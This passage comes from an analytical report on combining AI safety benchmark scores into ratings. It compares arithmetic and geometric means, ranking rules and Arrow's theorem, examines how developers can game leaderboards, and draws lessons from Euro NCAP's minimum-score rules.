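The example exaggerates the differences between the means, because the last points in a category usually cost more than the first. Suppose a full score still costs $1 million in one category and $4 million in the other, but the cost rises with the square of the safe rate. The arithmetic mean then leads to safe rates of 1.00 and 0.39, the geometric mean to 0.89 and 0.45, and the minimum to 0.57 in both categories. A larger budget also reduces the differences. In the original example, the arithmetic and geometric means lead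 to the same safe rates once the developer has $2 million, because harmful requests then reach 1.00 under both.

Developers rarely start from zero. Model A already has safe rates of 0.98 on harmful requests, 0.90 on privacy and 0.40 on prompt injection. If a point on prompt injection costs four times as much as a point in either of the other categories, its vendor will first bring privacy and harmful requests to 1.00 under the geometric mean, because a point on prompt injection raises the composite only 2.25 times as much as a point on privacy. Under the harmonic mean, it raises the composite 5.1 times as much, so the vendor will start with prompt injection. But Model A has only 12 points left to gain in its two strong categories combined, so a vendor with enough money will eventually work on prompt injection under any of these means.

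### The best weights for a linear score

Haupt and colleagues ask which weights a rating body should choose if it knows how developers will respond. They consider only weighted sums. Their model uses the following symbols, each of which, except r, stands for a list or table of numbers.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | The developer's effort on each activity, such as pretraining or fine-tuning |
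| y | The results on each test |
| A | How much a unit of each activity raises each result |
| C | The cost of effort, including any extra cost of doing two activities at once |
| Σ | The variances and covariances of the noise in the results |
| r | How strongly the developer dislikes risk |
| w | The value to society of one point on each test |
| v | The weight of each test in the published score |

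The results are y = Aa + ε, where ε is normally distributed noise. The published score is vᵀy, the weighted sum of the results (the raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the two lists can be multiplied). The developer maximises its expected score, minus the cost of its effort and a penalty for risk:

vᵀAa − ½aᵀCa − (r/2)vᵀΣv

The derivative with respect to a is zero when Aᵀv = Ca, so the best effort is a = C⁻¹Aᵀv. The expected results are then AC⁻¹Aᵀv, which Haupt and colleagues write as Mv. The matrix M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ measures how much the results improve when the weights rise. The cost of effort is ½vᵀMv.

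The rating body wants the value of the results to society, minus the same cost and risk:

wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − (r/2)vᵀΣv

The derivative with respect to v is zero when Mw = (M + rΣ)v, which gives the optimal weights:

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

With a single test, M and Σ are ordinary numbers, x and s, and the formula becomes

v* = xw / (x + rs)

If w and x are both 1, the best weight falls from 0.8 to 0.5 as rs rises from 0.25 to 1. A noisy test should get less weight because developers might spend heavily on real improvements and still get a poor result, so they need a higher expected return before they will invest.

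If there is no noise, or the developer doesn't mind risk, the formula reduces to v* = w (provided M has an inverse). Each test then gets a weight equal to its value, however much it costs to improve. Cost affects the weights only when there is noise and the developer is averse to risk. For example, suppose two unrelated categories are each worth 1, have costs of ½a₁² and 2a₂², and both have rs = 0.25. The best weights are then 0.80 for the first category and 0.50 for the second, which costs more to improve.

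These weights favour the category that is easier to improve, whereas a rating body that wants equal safe rates across categories has to favour the harder one. The two recommendations differ because Haupt and colleagues assume that a point is worth the same at every level, whatever the other scores are. That assumption suits separate harms, but not an attacker who looks for the weakest category. The formula therefore can't show whether a weighted sum is the right way to combine safety scores.

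A rating body can add prompts to a noisy category's test instead of lowering the category's weight. Part of Σ is sampling noise, which falls as the test gets longer, so the weight can stay close to w. A longer test doesn't reduce the rest of Σ, which comes from training, since two runs with the same budget can produce models of different quality.

Haupt and colleagues also derive a version in which two identical developers compete for a prize that goes to the higher score. The formula has the same form, but r becomes a number that depends on the size of the prize and can be negative. When the prize is very large, developers spend more on improvement than the improvement is worth, and the best weights shift towards noisier tests to discourage this overspending.

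### An audit of a capability benchmark

Haupt and colleagues also collected data on the three ingredients of the mathematical derivation: value, ease of improvement, and noise. They studied OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice tests of knowledge, reasoning and common sense. They estimated a rough substitute for each ingredient, without calculating v* itself, and looked for questions that did badly on these estimates.

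The measure of value came from a survey of 1,500 workers, who said how much they wanted AI to automate their tasks and how much human involvement they wanted. A language model matched each test question to five kinds of work, such as analysing data or scheduling. In the analysis of automation, only 6 per cent of the questions' weight fell on work where people welcomed AI both as a replacement and as an assistant. Between 27 and 29 per cent fell on work where they wanted little or no AI. Mathematics questions did worst. For each of the 52 in a sample of 317 questions, some general-knowledge question was at least as good on both measures of worker preference and better on one.

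To estimate ease of improvement, Haupt and colleagues compared versions of a 4-billion-parameter model given different amounts of three kinds of training. Fine-tuning on worked examples was the most efficient way to improve results on 50 per cent of the questions, reinforcement learning on 35 per cent, and more pretraining on 14 per cent. Questions that responded best to pretraining took 29 times as many resources to improve, at the median, as those that responded best to fine-tuning. They infer that a plain average gives developers an incentive to work on whatever fine-tuning can improve.

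That inference fits the theory, but the cost estimates are weak evidence for it. The fine-tuning examples were all mathematics problems, so the estimate for a question about dog training or philosophy measures how much training on mathematics improves performance on that question. A developer that wanted to improve a model's answers on philosophy would use different examples, and the cost would be different. The estimates for pretraining also rest on only three versions of the model.

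To measure noise, they compared eight training runs of a much smaller model that differed only in their random starting conditions. Results varied most on tests with wrong answers written to look plausible. HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a passage, had about three times as much unexplained noise as the general-knowledge test MMLU, after an adjustment for difficulty.

A safety rating body could use the same method but none of these numbers. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that worker preferences leave out AI's effects on safety, and OLMES contains no tests of refusal, privacy or prompt injection. The rating body would need estimates of the harm a typical failure causes in each category, and training experiments that vary the amount of safety training. Noise would be the easiest to measure because anyone with several trained versions of a model can run the tests on all of them.

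The matrix M would also differ for safety. On capability tests, more training tends to raise many results together, but safety training can improve one result while making another worse, as happens with over-refusal. The score therefore has to include a test of harmless requests. Without one, the developer is in the same position as in the first example, where a strong reward for the tested task ended all work on the untested one.

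### Whether competition ranks models correctly

On a leaderboard, the reward for an improvement depends on what rivals do. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models this as a game. Every model has a true quality, which the developers know and the rating body doesn't. A developer can raise its score with training aimed at the benchmark, and its reward depends only on its final rank. The paper assumes that such training has diminishing returns, and that closing the gap never gets easier for a weaker model as the target score rises.

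A better model never scores below a worse one in any equilibrium, meaning a set of fixed choices that no developer wants to change on its own. The better model needs less training to reach a given score, so if the developer of the worse model finds it worthwhile to overtake a stronger rival, the rival must find it worthwhile to retake the lead.

The second result is that there may be no equilibrium. Chen and colleagues prove that one exists only if nobody trains for the benchmark at all, and that this is stable only if

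cost of overtaking the next model ≥ extra reward for the higher rank

for every pair of neighbours. Suppose first place is worth $10 million more than second, and the second developer can overtake the first for $1 million. It will do so. The first developer then spends a little to regain its lead, which makes the second developer's spending pointless. The second developer would be better off stopping, after which the first could stop too, and the cycle would begin again. At any moment in this cycle, the ranking might be right or wrong.

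Both results are theorems. The paper's abstract goes further, stating that current benchmarks have no equilibrium, but that is true only where the reward for a higher rank outweighs the effort of reaching it, and the paper has no data on real rewards. In places, the paper attributes the instability to small differences in reward between ranks. The theorem implies the opposite, since a small extra reward is less likely to outweigh the effort of overtaking. Small differences in *score* do cause instability, because they make overtaking easier.

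Chen and colleagues recommend *tune-before-test*, in which the rating body trains every model on the same benchmark-specific data before testing it. Each model is then closer to the best score it can reach, so further training of the same kind gains less. They tested this on five sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 using Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Without the shared training, 18 extra training steps were enough for one model to overtake the next, but after 3,000 shared steps it would take 384,668 extra steps.

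The direction of that effect is convincing, but the researchers got the larger figure by extrapolating. They fitted curves to runs of up to 3,000 steps and extended them to more than 100 times that length. They also used a model's size as a stand-in for its true quality, which is reasonable within one family of models but would not work for comparing models from different developers.

Tune-before-test is harder to justify for safety. It is useful for finding out what a model could do after suitable training, but a buyer needs to know whether the model on sale resists prompt injection. If the rating body first trained every model to resist it, the score would describe models that nobody can buy. The method also requires the vendor to let outsiders train its model.

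The theorems treat quality as a single number, which Chen and colleagues note can be a weighted sum of several abilities. In that case, a ranking is correct if it follows the benchmark's own weights. If a safety composite gave prompt injection too little weight, the models would still be ranked by that composite at equilibrium, and competition would not correct the weight.

### Whether developers specialise or become alike

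A scoring rule can also affect how much the models on the market differ. Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, study users who pick a model separately for each task and sometimes pick the wrong one. They compare two rewards for developers. The win rate is how often users choose a model, and the weighted win rate multiplies that by the quality of the model's answers.

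In one of their examples, an existing model has a quality of 5 on each of two tasks, and a new developer has 12 points to divide between them. An even split wins 73 per cent of the choices. Putting all the points into one task wins nearly all the choices on that task and almost none on the other, or 50 per cent overall. A developer paid by win rate would prefer the even split. Under the weighted win rate, the even split earns 8.8 (6 × 0.73 for each task), while putting all the points into one task earns 12.0.

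Donahue and Raghavan prove that the pattern is general. A sufficiently strong newcomer that maximises its win rate will spread its quality so that it wins equally often on every task, while one that maximises the weighted win rate will put all of it into a single task. In the first case, users would have been better off with a newcomer that specialised. They also report that benchmark data support the theory.

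For safety, this recommendation should be reversed. Specialist models help users who can choose one model for coding and another for translation. But a company that deploys an assistant exposes the same model to harmful requests, privacy attacks and prompt injection, and can't send each attack to the model that handles it best. A rating body should therefore prefer rules that reward consistent results across tests, as the geometric mean does to some extent.

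Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, ask when developers scored with the same weights end up with the same strengths. In their model, developers differ in how well they turn investment into each capability. They prove that similar developers will build similar models under conditions that keep the equilibrium stable, and that large enough differences in cost will keep models different.

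Shared weights can also lead very different developers to produce similar models. In one numerically solved example, two developers have different technologies, and the two categories have weights of 0.35 and 0.65. Both developers put all their investment into whichever activity most improves the heavier category, and their models end up with almost the same profile. If a safety composite had this effect, every vendor might neglect the same category, and a buyer could not avoid the weakness by switching to a rival.

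The evidence is more mixed. Raman and colleagues analyzed the Arena's ratings of 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026, in eight categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. After adjusting for each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty, they found that developers' profiles of strengths and weaknesses were no more alike than expected by chance, apart from some clusters. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer stayed above or below expectation in every quarter. Some of that persistence is unsurprising, because the same model can represent a developer for several quarters. The differences between strengths and weaknesses grew at first and later shrank.

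Developers improved most where they were behind. Across 106 changes of a developer's top model, each additional 10 points behind the best rival was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. Random error in the ratings can create this pattern, because a model rated too low by chance will seem both further behind and quicker to improve. The researchers estimated this effect by splitting one set of votes in half, and found that it accounted for only about 1 of those 4.8 points.

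Raman and colleagues don't claim that leaderboards caused any of this. Developers also learn from one another's published research, and customers complain about weaknesses even when there is no ranking. Raghavan (2024) argued in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* that competition for customers may lead developers to diversify, so the market and the leaderboard could have opposite effects.

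Overall performance has converged. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the Arena's top model and the tenth fell by 53 per cent, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66 per cent. In the game that Chen and colleagues describe, overtaking a rival takes less effort when the gap is smaller. Unless the rewards for a higher rank have also fallen, developers now have more reason to train for the test than they did in 2024.

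## Scores based on rankings, and how many tests must be gamed

If a leaderboard ranks models by the arithmetic mean of their test scores, a developer can reach first place by training for only a few of the tests, because a large gain on one test offsets small deficits on many others. Some leaderboards limit this by using only the models' order on each test and ignoring how far apart their scores are.

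### Three ways to combine rankings

The third competitor here is Model C, which lost to Model B in every category when vendors could choose their own weights. The table ranks the models by safe rate.

| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | A (0.98) | B (0.80) | C (0.75) |
| Privacy | A (0.90) | B (0.76) | C (0.74) |
| Prompt injection | B (0.70) | C (0.65) | A (0.40) |

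A model's *mean win rate* is the share of rival models it beats on a test, averaged over all tests. Model A beats both rivals on harmful requests and privacy but neither on prompt injection, so its mean win rate is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 0.67. Model B beats one rival on each of the first two tests and both on prompt injection, which also gives 0.67. Model C gets 0.17.

The *Borda count* gives a model one point for each rival it beats on each test. A and B have 4 points each and C has 1. If no models tie on a test, the Borda count and the mean win rate produce the same ranking, because one is a constant multiple of the other.

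*Pairwise majority* compares two models at a time and ranks the one that wins on more tests higher. A beats B by two tests to one, and beats C by the same margin, so A comes first. B's 30-point lead over A on prompt injection counts the same as its 2-point lead over C on privacy.

Unlike the geometric mean, all three rules rank the models the same way whether the inputs are safe rates or failure rates, and adding easy prompts that every model passes doesn't change the result.

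The mean win rate has a different weakness because it depends on which other models are included. If A and B were the only models, A would lead by 0.67 to 0.33. Adding C produces a tie, although C is worse than B on every test. If a fourth model with safe rates of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.60 were added, B would lead by 0.78 to 0.67. B beats both C and the fourth model on all three tests, while A beats each of them on only two, so B's vendor could take first place by entering two weak models of its own.

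### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for combining rankings has some defect of this kind. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate his theorem with tests as the voters and models as the candidates. If there are at least three models and several tests, no rule that uses only the order of the models can meet all of these conditions:

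- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a consistent overall ranking.
- If every test puts one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of two models depends only on their order on each test, and other models have no effect on it.
- No single test always decides the overall ranking.

The mean win rate breaks the fourth condition. Pairwise majority meets it but can break the second, because majority preferences can form a cycle. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found an example when they compared three models' accuracy, speed and brevity on formal logic questions. GPT-4 was more accurate and briefer than Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 was more accurate and faster than GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was faster and briefer than GPT-4. Each model lost to one of the others on two of the three measures, so pairwise majority ranked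 none of them first.

The theorem doesn't apply to an average of the scores themselves, because the average uses more than their order. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, compared the methods on GLUE, a collection of language tests with results for 30 systems. They began with two random systems, added others one at a time, and counted how often an addition changed the order of the first two. Over 50 runs, this happened about eight times per run under the Borda count, about three times under the Copeland rule, and never under the arithmetic or geometric mean. The Copeland rule ranks each system by its majority wins minus its majority losses, so adding a third system can change the totals of the first two even though the majority between them stays the same.

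Averages can also be unstable. Zhang and Hardt replaced some of the correct answers in a test with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models but should not change their order. This change rearranged the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by average score. Across 18 benchmarks of both kinds, they found that the more the tests disagreed about the models, the more such irrelevant changes could alter the ranking. A safety composite that covers refusal, privacy and prompt injection includes tests that disagree, so its builders should expect some instability whichever rule they choose.

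### When rankings escape the theorem

Arrow's first condition is stricter than a benchmark needs, since real test results don't come in every possible combination. *Beyond Arrow* identifies three patterns under which pairwise majority meets all the other conditions. The paper counts accuracy, speed and length of output as votes, but tests could be used instead.

One pattern is *single-peaked* rankings, in which the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. For example, suppose a rating body could order models from most cautious to most permissive. A test of refusing harmful requests would rank the most cautious model highest, and a test of answering harmless ones would rank the most permissive model highest. These two tests would put the models in opposite orders, but no circle could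 arise if every other test's ranking also had a single peak along the same line.

In the second pattern, *group-separable* rankings, any set of models can be split into two parts so that every measure ranks all of one part above all of the other. For the first two patterns, the proof requires an odd number of measures. The third pattern is near-agreement, where no two measures disagree about more than one pair of models. The rankings of Models A, B and C are single-peaked along the line A, B, C, so their majority ranking is consistent.

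Gordienko and colleagues looked for these patterns in the 57 subjects of the general-knowledge test MMLU, using results from HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a family of leaderboards from Stanford University. They tried 83 sets of models with 42 combinations of measures. In 46.5 per cent of these settings, at least one pattern held in all 57 subjects. Majorities gave a consistent ranking in 93.7 per cent of the individual cases, compared with 66.6 per cent for random rankings.

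These figures are encouraging, but they overstate how often rankings are consistent. Four of the six measures were versions of accuracy that differed mainly in how strictly they matched the answer, so they were almost bound to give similar rankings. Using only one accuracy measure, alongside speed and length, lowered the share of consistent rankings to 80.8 per cent. Most of the model sets also contained only three to five models, and the patterns became rarer in larger sets. Of 80 data sets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results, only 40 gave a consistent ranking, though on another 21 one model beat every other.

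A rating body can calculate the majority ranking and check for circles directly, without first finding one of the patterns. If no model beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues recommend publishing a shortlist, the smallest group whose members each beat every model outside it.

### Training on a test as bribing a voter

Arrow's theorem takes the rankings as given, but someone may benefit from altering them. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 studied voting rules that always pick one winner, allow any ranking, and give at least three candidates a chance of winning. They proved that under any such rule, unless one voter always decides the result, a voter can sometimes do better by submitting a false ranking.

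In the example, A and B tie with 4 Borda points each. Suppose ties go to B, and whoever runs the privacy test wants A to win. That person could report the order as A, C, B instead of A, B, C. B would drop to 3 points and A would win.

A test has no wishes of its own, so the theorem matters for benchmarks only when people can influence the results. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, add that it doesn't show how difficult the manipulation is. They study one that any developer can attempt, which is to include a test's data in a model's training. (Selective reporting, discussed earlier, needs no training at all.)

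They treat each test as a voter and training on its data as a bribe. A bribe moves the developer's model up that test's ranking and leaves the other models in the same order. Each test has a fixed price, however far the model rises, so the developer should push its model to first place on every test it pays for. Election researchers call this problem *shift bribery* and have worked out how hard it is to solve under several voting rules.

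Under the Borda count, finding the cheapest set of tests to bribe is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast method for solving every case would also give fast solutions to a large class of difficult problems. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The result also applies to the mean win rate when no models tie on any test.

NP-hardness gives little protection in practice because it concerns the worst case, and benchmarks are small enough for a developer to solve the problem exactly. Gordienko and colleagues ran all their calculations, which covered thousands of models, in about two hours on a laptop. When every test costs the same to game, a known fast method also finds a plan that uses at most one and a half times the minimum number of tests, plus one. The developer needs its rivals' scores for this, but leaderboards publish them.

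#### The theorem for the arithmetic mean

Under the arithmetic mean, the cheapest plan is easy to find. Let m be the number of tests, M the model's mean and M* the leader's mean. Let g₁ be the largest gain the developer can make by training on one test, g₂ the next largest, and so on. The smallest number of tests that brings the model level with the leader is the smallest k for which

g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ ≥ m × (M* − M)

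Gaining g points on one of m tests raises the mean by g/m, so the total gain has to reach m times the deficit in the mean. To game as few tests as possible, the developer starts with the test that offers the largest gain, then takes the next largest, and so on, because no other choice of k tests gives a larger total. If training on every test still leaves a gap, the model can't reach the top.

#### Extending it to the geometric mean

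Gordienko and colleagues don't cover the geometric mean, but the same argument works if logarithms replace the scores. (This extension is not in their paper.) Provided every score is above zero, raising a test score from x to y adds ln(y/x) to the sum of the logarithms. If G is the model's geometric mean and G* the leader's, the condition becomes

ln(y₁/x₁) + … + ln(yₖ/xₖ) ≥ m × ln(G*/G)

with the largest logarithmic gains first. If the tests have unequal weights, the developer multiplies each gain by its weight before sorting, and the factor m disappears from the right-hand side.

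Suppose a model scores 0.80 on nine tests and 0.05 on a tenth, and training on a test's data gives it a perfect score on that test.

| Tests gamed | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.725 | 0.606 |
| One of the nine strong tests | 0.745 | 0.620 |
| All nine strong tests | 0.905 | 0.741 |
| The weak test only | 0.820 | 0.818 |

A rival that scores 0.80 on all ten tests has an arithmetic and a geometric mean of 0.80. To overtake it under the arithmetic mean, the developer could game the weak test or any four of the others. Gaming the weak test would also be enough under the geometric mean, but gaming all nine others would not.

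The geometric mean therefore leaves the developer fewer ways to cheat, but gaming a single test can still be enough. It also raises the gain from gaming that test from 9.5 points to 21. Model A is in the same position with prompt injection. A rating body that uses the geometric mean should check most carefully for leaked test data in the categories with low scores.

### Experiments on two benchmarks

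Gordienko and colleagues calculated, for each model on two real benchmarks, the smallest number of tests its developer would have to game to rank it first. On MMLU, they used 22 models and treated each of the 57 subjects as a separate test. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, they used 4,507 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The table gives the median of this number for all models and for the quarter with the highest average scores. The "median score" rule ranks models by their middle test result.

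| Rule | MMLU: all models | MMLU: best quarter | BIG-Bench Hard: all models | BIG-Bench Hard: best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 6.5 (11%) | 13 (54%) | 9 (38%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 9.5 (17%) | 12 (50%) | 10 (42%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 18 (32%) | 12 (50%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 21 (37%) | 22 (92%) | 18 (75%) |

The mean win rate was the hardest rule to game on both benchmarks. Many of the BIG-Bench Hard models are variants uploaded by the same account, but keeping only each account's best model lowered the median number of tests that must be gamed under the mean win rate only from 22 to 21. Developers in the best quarter have the most to gain from first place, so their figures matter most. On MMLU, they would need to game about half as many tests as a typical developer under the mean win rate, and well under half as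 many under the arithmetic mean.

On MMLU, three of the 22 models could rank first under the arithmetic mean by gaming five or fewer subjects. Under the mean win rate, only one could, and it must be the model that was already first and didn't need to game any. These shares are uncertain because the data include so few developers. The 95 per cent interval for the arithmetic mean is 0 to 32 per cent of models.

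The arithmetic mean is easier to game than the mean win rate because it rewards a model for beating its rivals by a wide margin. If the best honest score on a test is 0.60 and a gamed model scores 1.00, the extra 0.40 offsets deficits on other tests. Under the mean win rate, the model gets the same credit for 0.61 as for 1.00, so it has to overtake its rivals on many tests.

#### The assumption of a perfect score

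In their experiments, Gordienko and colleagues assume that a model gets a perfect score of 1 on a gamed test, and that training on that test doesn't change the model's other scores. They acknowledge that this is generous to the developer, since leaked data may help only partly and may harm other results.

The assumption also exaggerates the difference between the rules. Suppose training lifted a model only just above its best rival on each gamed test. The mean win rate would require as many gamed tests as before, because a model that ranks first gets the same win rate whatever its margin. The arithmetic mean would usually require more, because the gains would be smaller. The mean win rate might still be harder to game, but with realistic cheating the gap would probably be smaller than the one between 28 and 78 per cent.

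The assumption that other scores stay the same is doubtful for safety tests too. Training a model to refuse every request in one test of harmful requests would probably raise its score on similar tests, so a developer could game several tests by training on one. The number of tests that must be gamed would then overstate the effort required.

A safety composite also has far fewer parts than MMLU, and with three categories, the choice of rule makes little difference. Model C could reach first place under the arithmetic or geometric mean by gaming any one test. Under the mean win rate, a perfect score on harmful requests or privacy would put Model C in a three-way tie for first.

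### What ranking rules cost

A tiny difference can have a large effect on a mean win rate. Suppose ten rivals all have a safe rate of 0.801 on harmful requests. If Model B gave two more safe responses out of 1,000, its safe rate would rise from 0.800 to 0.802, and it would beat all ten rivals instead of losing to them. Its win rate in that category would rise from 0 to 1, and its overall score by a third, even though the standard error of its safe rate is 1.3 percentage points. But if no rival scored between 0.41 and 0.70 on prompt injection, B's score there could fall from 0.70 to 0.41 without changing its win rate.

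Close scores are common on real leaderboards. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) found that adjacent models in HELM's ranking, which then used the mean win rate, often swapped places even when the calculation used every available test question. It concluded that "discussing the top model is pointless", although models two places apart were much easier to tell apart.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, count corrupted records instead of gamed tests. A record is one comparison of two models, such as a vote on Chatbot Arena or their results on one test question. They calculate how many records an attacker would have to forge or alter before the claim that one model leads another lost its statistical guarantee. If a model wins 55 per cent of its comparisons, every ten new votes let the claim withstand roughly one more forged vote. In 1.8 million Arena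 votes, the claim for clearly separated models could withstand about 2,000 forgeries. But when the guarantee had to cover all pairs of models at once, they could not guarantee the order of the top two on any of five benchmarks of leading models. A scoring rule that counts each of these leads as a full win treats their order as certain.

The most serious drawback of using rankings for a safety score is that they don't measure absolute safety. If every model's safe rates fell by half, all the mean win rates would stay the same. A model that ranks first on every test has a mean win rate of 1, even if it fails most of the prompts. Making it safer wouldn't raise its score, so its vendor has less incentive to improve it unless a rival catches up.

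#### Why HELM changed its rule

HELM's early leaderboards used the mean win rate because their tests had different metrics. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) explained in *HELM Lite* that it made little sense to average accuracy with, for example, a measure of translation quality, whereas a win means the same on any scale. They acknowledged that a mean win rate can't be interpreted in isolation, because it depends on all the models in the comparison.

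In March 2025, HELM switched from the mean win rate to the mean score for a new leaderboard of 22 models and five tests. Xu, Mai and Liang (2025) wrote in *HELM Capabilities* that they made the change because the mean win rate depends on which models are compared, and because small variations in test scores can reverse ranks. They converted the one test scored from 1 to 10 to a 0-to-1 scale like the others so that the scores could be averaged.

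Neither reason concerned gaming, and Gordienko and colleagues argue that resistance to gaming should also count. Their evidence suggests that HELM moved to a rule that is easier to game. Still, the case for the mean score is stronger for safety tests than it was for HELM. Safe rates are all shares of prompts, which mostly removes the problem of different metrics. Buyers also need to know how often a model fails, as well as which model fails least.

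A rating body can publish a mean and still calculate the win rate as a check. If a model comes first by mean score but much lower by win rate, it ranks first because of large leads on a few tests. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, topped the new HELM leaderboard by 0.679 to 0.674, which Xu and colleagues attribute mainly to its high score on a test of olympiad mathematics. A vendor can earn such a lead honestly, but the rating body then knows which test to repeat with new questions.

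## Minimum scores, fixed test sets and hidden prompts

Model A has the highest plain average although it fails 30 of 50 prompt injection tests. A rating body can prevent such a result by setting a minimum score, or *floor*, for every category. Euro NCAP, which publishes star ratings of new cars, uses floors together with strict rules about what it tests.

### Minimum scores for cars

Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) divides the rating into four stages, each scored out of 100. Safe Driving covers features such as driver monitoring, Crash Avoidance covers automatic braking and lane keeping, Crash Protection covers the crash tests, and Post-Crash Safety covers rescue and emergency calls. A car needs at least 80 per cent in every stage for five stars, 70 per cent for four, and so on down to 40 per cent for one. The stages have weights, but Euro NCAP uses them only to choose the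 best cars of the year.

Carmakers have two years to adapt, during which the floors for Safe Driving and Crash Avoidance are lower.

| Stage | Five stars: 2026 | Five stars: 2027 | Five stars: full rule | Four stars: 2026 | Four stars: 2027 | Four stars: full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Driving | 60% | 70% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Crash Avoidance | 70% | 80% | 80% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
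| Crash Protection | 80% | 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Post-Crash Safety | 80% | 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Euro NCAP allows a little compensation between stages. A car can use up to five surplus points from one stage to reach the minimum score in a neighbouring one, but only among the first three stages, and it can use each surplus point only once.

Other rules prevent strong results from offsetting a serious weakness within a stage. A car that meets every five-star minimum still gets only four stars if any body region of a crash-test dummy is rated red. A car earns no points for avoiding frontal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists unless it scores at least 10 of the 20 points for protecting them in an impact.

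The table shows how much the temporary relief matters. Its last column gives each published score's surplus over the full floor for the relevant star level.

| Car | Safe Driving | Crash Avoidance | Crash Protection | Post-Crash Safety | Stars in 2026 | Stars under the full floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZEEKR 7GT | 79% | 89% | 93% | 95% | 5 | 5 |
| Mercedes GLE | 74% | 87% | 90% | 92% | 5 | 4 |
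| AION UT | 66% | 74% | 91% | 88% | 5 | 4 |
| Nissan Leaf | 59% | 58% | 78% | 85% | 4 | 2 |

The AION UT, a Chinese electric hatchback that Euro NCAP (2026) rated in September, got its fifth star only because of the relief. It misses the full floor by 14 points in Safe Driving and by 6 in Crash Avoidance. Even four stars would require moving four points from Crash Avoidance to Safe Driving. The Leaf misses the 2026 four-star floor for Crash Avoidance by two points, so its rating must have relied on the compensation rule. Ta Nea's *EuroNCAP* (2026) attributes the Leaf's weak result mainly to the lack of standard front corner radar.

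Fourteen cars earned five stars under the 2026 rules in the July, September and November rounds. Only the ZEEKR 7GT, whose scores appear in Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026), would have earned five stars under the full minimum scores, and it would have needed one point of compensation. Gemelli's *Nuovi test Euro NCAP 2026* (2026) also links the high share of five-star cars to the transitional relief. A transition period is reasonable because carmakers design a model years before they sell it. But a buyer who sees five stars cannot tell whether the car meets the full standard, so a rating body that grants such relief should print the year and the minimum scores beside the grade.

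### A floor for Models A and B

With a floor of 0.70 in each category, Model A fails because its safe rate on prompt injection is 0.40. No improvement on harmful requests or privacy can change that. Model B passes, but with 35 safe responses out of 50 it sits exactly on the line, and the standard error of its result is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 50) = 0.065

If B's true safe rate is 0.70, it would pass a repeat of the test 57 per cent of the time. A model with a true rate of 0.65 would pass 28 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.75 would fail 16 per cent of the time. A vendor can exploit this by entering several versions of a model. If five versions each have a true rate of 0.65 and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 81 per cent.

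The rating body could demand stronger evidence. To keep the chance of passing a model with a true safe-response rate of exactly 0.70 below 5 per cent, it would have to require at least 41 safe responses out of 50. A model with a true rate of 0.75 would then fail 84 per cent of the time. Using 500 prompts would lower the pass mark from 82 per cent to about 74 per cent, so this stricter standard is much fairer to vendors when the test is long.

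Euro NCAP says it created the compensation rule "primarily to improve the mathematical stability of the rating". A similar five-point allowance would let B pass with 33 safe responses, because it has six points to spare on privacy. B's chance of passing a repeat would rise to 78 per cent, but a model with a true rate of 0.65 and enough surplus elsewhere would also pass about half the time. For models with that surplus, the allowance mostly lowers the minimum from 0.70 to 0.65.

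More floors also cause more false failures. With a floor of 0.70 and 50 prompts per category, a model with a true safe rate of 0.75 in each of ten categories would pass all ten only 17 per cent of the time. A single floor for every category also does not account for different base rates. In Contreras's data, the best of 20 models scored 45.5 per cent on privacy and impersonation, so all 20 would fail a floor of 0.70 in that category.

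### Bunching at the line

A floor changes which improvements benefit a vendor. Model B passes with a safe rate of 0.70 on prompt injection, and raising that rate to 0.80 would not change the result. A vendor whose model scores 0.68, however, has a strong reason to raise it to 0.70. When many vendors respond this way, many results fall just above the floor and few fall just below it, which economists call *bunching*.

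In the earlier budget example, where a full score costs $1 million on harmful requests and $4 million on prompt injection, a developer can reach 0.70 in both for $3.5 million. Spending the same amount to reach 1.00 and 0.625 would raise the average from 0.70 to 0.81 but miss the 0.70 minimum for prompt injection. The minimum is worth the lower average if an attacker can choose the weaker category. A developer with only $3 million cannot pass and may stop trying. Having several grades, as Euro NCAP does, gives developers of weak products a more reachable target, although each grade adds another threshold for results to cluster around.

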